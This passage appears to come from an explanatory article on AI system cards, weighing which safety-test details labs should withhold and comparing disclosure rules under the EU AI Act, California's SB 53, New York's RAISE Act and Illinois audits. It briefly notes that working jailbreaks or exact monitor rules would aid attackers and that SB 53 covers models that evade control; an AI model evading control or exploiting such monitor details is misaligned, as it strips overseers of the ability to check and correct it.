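Google withheld the human data sources, citing safety and security. That reason has some basis, since someone who knew the suppliers might try to plant bad data with them. But a company can use "security" to justify withholding almost anything, so it helps to ask what an outsider could do with the information.

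Some details should clearly be withheld. The questions in a weapons test could teach someone about weapons, and if published, they would also end up in training data and spoil the test. A working jailbreak or the exact rules of a monitor would help attackers. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into for a similar reason.

It is much harder to see the danger in disclosing the number of questions, the experts' average score, the indicative threshold, the model version, the number of attempts, or the score that would have changed the decision. Most complaints about system cards concern such facts. Rankings on ordinary benchmarks already give criminals a fair idea of which model to attack, so exact scores may add little. According to thezvi, Google keeps its description of Argon's safeguards vague on trade-secret grounds, which is a legitimate commercial reason but not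 a safety argument.

### What the law requires

Until 2025, outsiders could hold a laboratory to little more than promises like those Google made in Seoul and to the US government. Four sets of rules now require more, or soon will.

| Rules | Start | Main requirement | Must test results be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | A detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office | Only in a high-level summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
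| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public report by the time a new model is deployed | Yes, in summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Requirements close to California's, with faster incident reports | Yes, in summary |
| Illinois | 2028, for audits | Audits | An audit requirement does not by itself make them public |

SB 53 has the most direct effect on system cards. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. When such a company deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but it must say what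 kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Google's conduct in March 2025 would probably have broken SB 53 if the law had existed then. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others, except when the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview open to the public is hard to fit into that exception. The limited release of Argon on 30 September is less clear, because the defenders in the Fairwind programme were both giving Google feedback and using the model for real work.

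GPT-5.4 Pro illustrates another ambiguity in the law, which doesn't make clear whether a company has "substantially modified" a model by giving it more time to think. The answer could depend on the trained weights, which may be identical, or on what the product can do. Only the second reading would reliably cover important changes in capability.

The law sets firmer rules for when results must be published than for their quality. It requires a summary of results, but does not require a score to come with a threshold, an expert baseline or an explanation of what would have changed the decision. Google's six pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro might have satisfied it if they had appeared in March. The required summaries cover assessments made under the company's own framework, so a company that promises fewer tests has less to report. SB 53's definition of catastrophe covers weapons, cyber attacks and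 other serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, and models that evade control. Manipulation has no category of its own, so Google's 15 pages on it are largely voluntary.

The EU's AI Act binds all providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. A company that signs the Code sends the regulator, the AI Office, a model report with its risk assessments and results, and must normally involve independent outside evaluators. It publishes a summary only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive information. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy on METR's website, likewise commits the company to publishing summaries of model reports "as necessary".

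An advantage of the European arrangement is that officials can read and ask about details that a company could never safely publish. But independent researchers, who found many of the problems in this field, including selective comparisons and missing baselines, cannot examine the material that only officials receive. The Code may still have encouraged longer public reports, because a company that has already written hundreds of pages for Brussels can publish an edited version with little extra work. Google says it expanded its reporting on Argon because capabilities are advancing quickly and the public is owed more transparency.

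New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. A company that already meets SB 53 should therefore need few changes to its system cards. The laws differ more on enforcement. New York requires companies to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and sets up an office within its financial regulator to oversee companies.

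Readers of a system card have to trust that the company ran the tests it describes, but under the audits in Illinois, an auditor with access to the records could check. How much this achieves will depend on the standard the auditor applies. An audit against Google's own framework can establish that the company did what it said it would do about a model "approaching" a critical level, but it would reveal little about whether that was enough.
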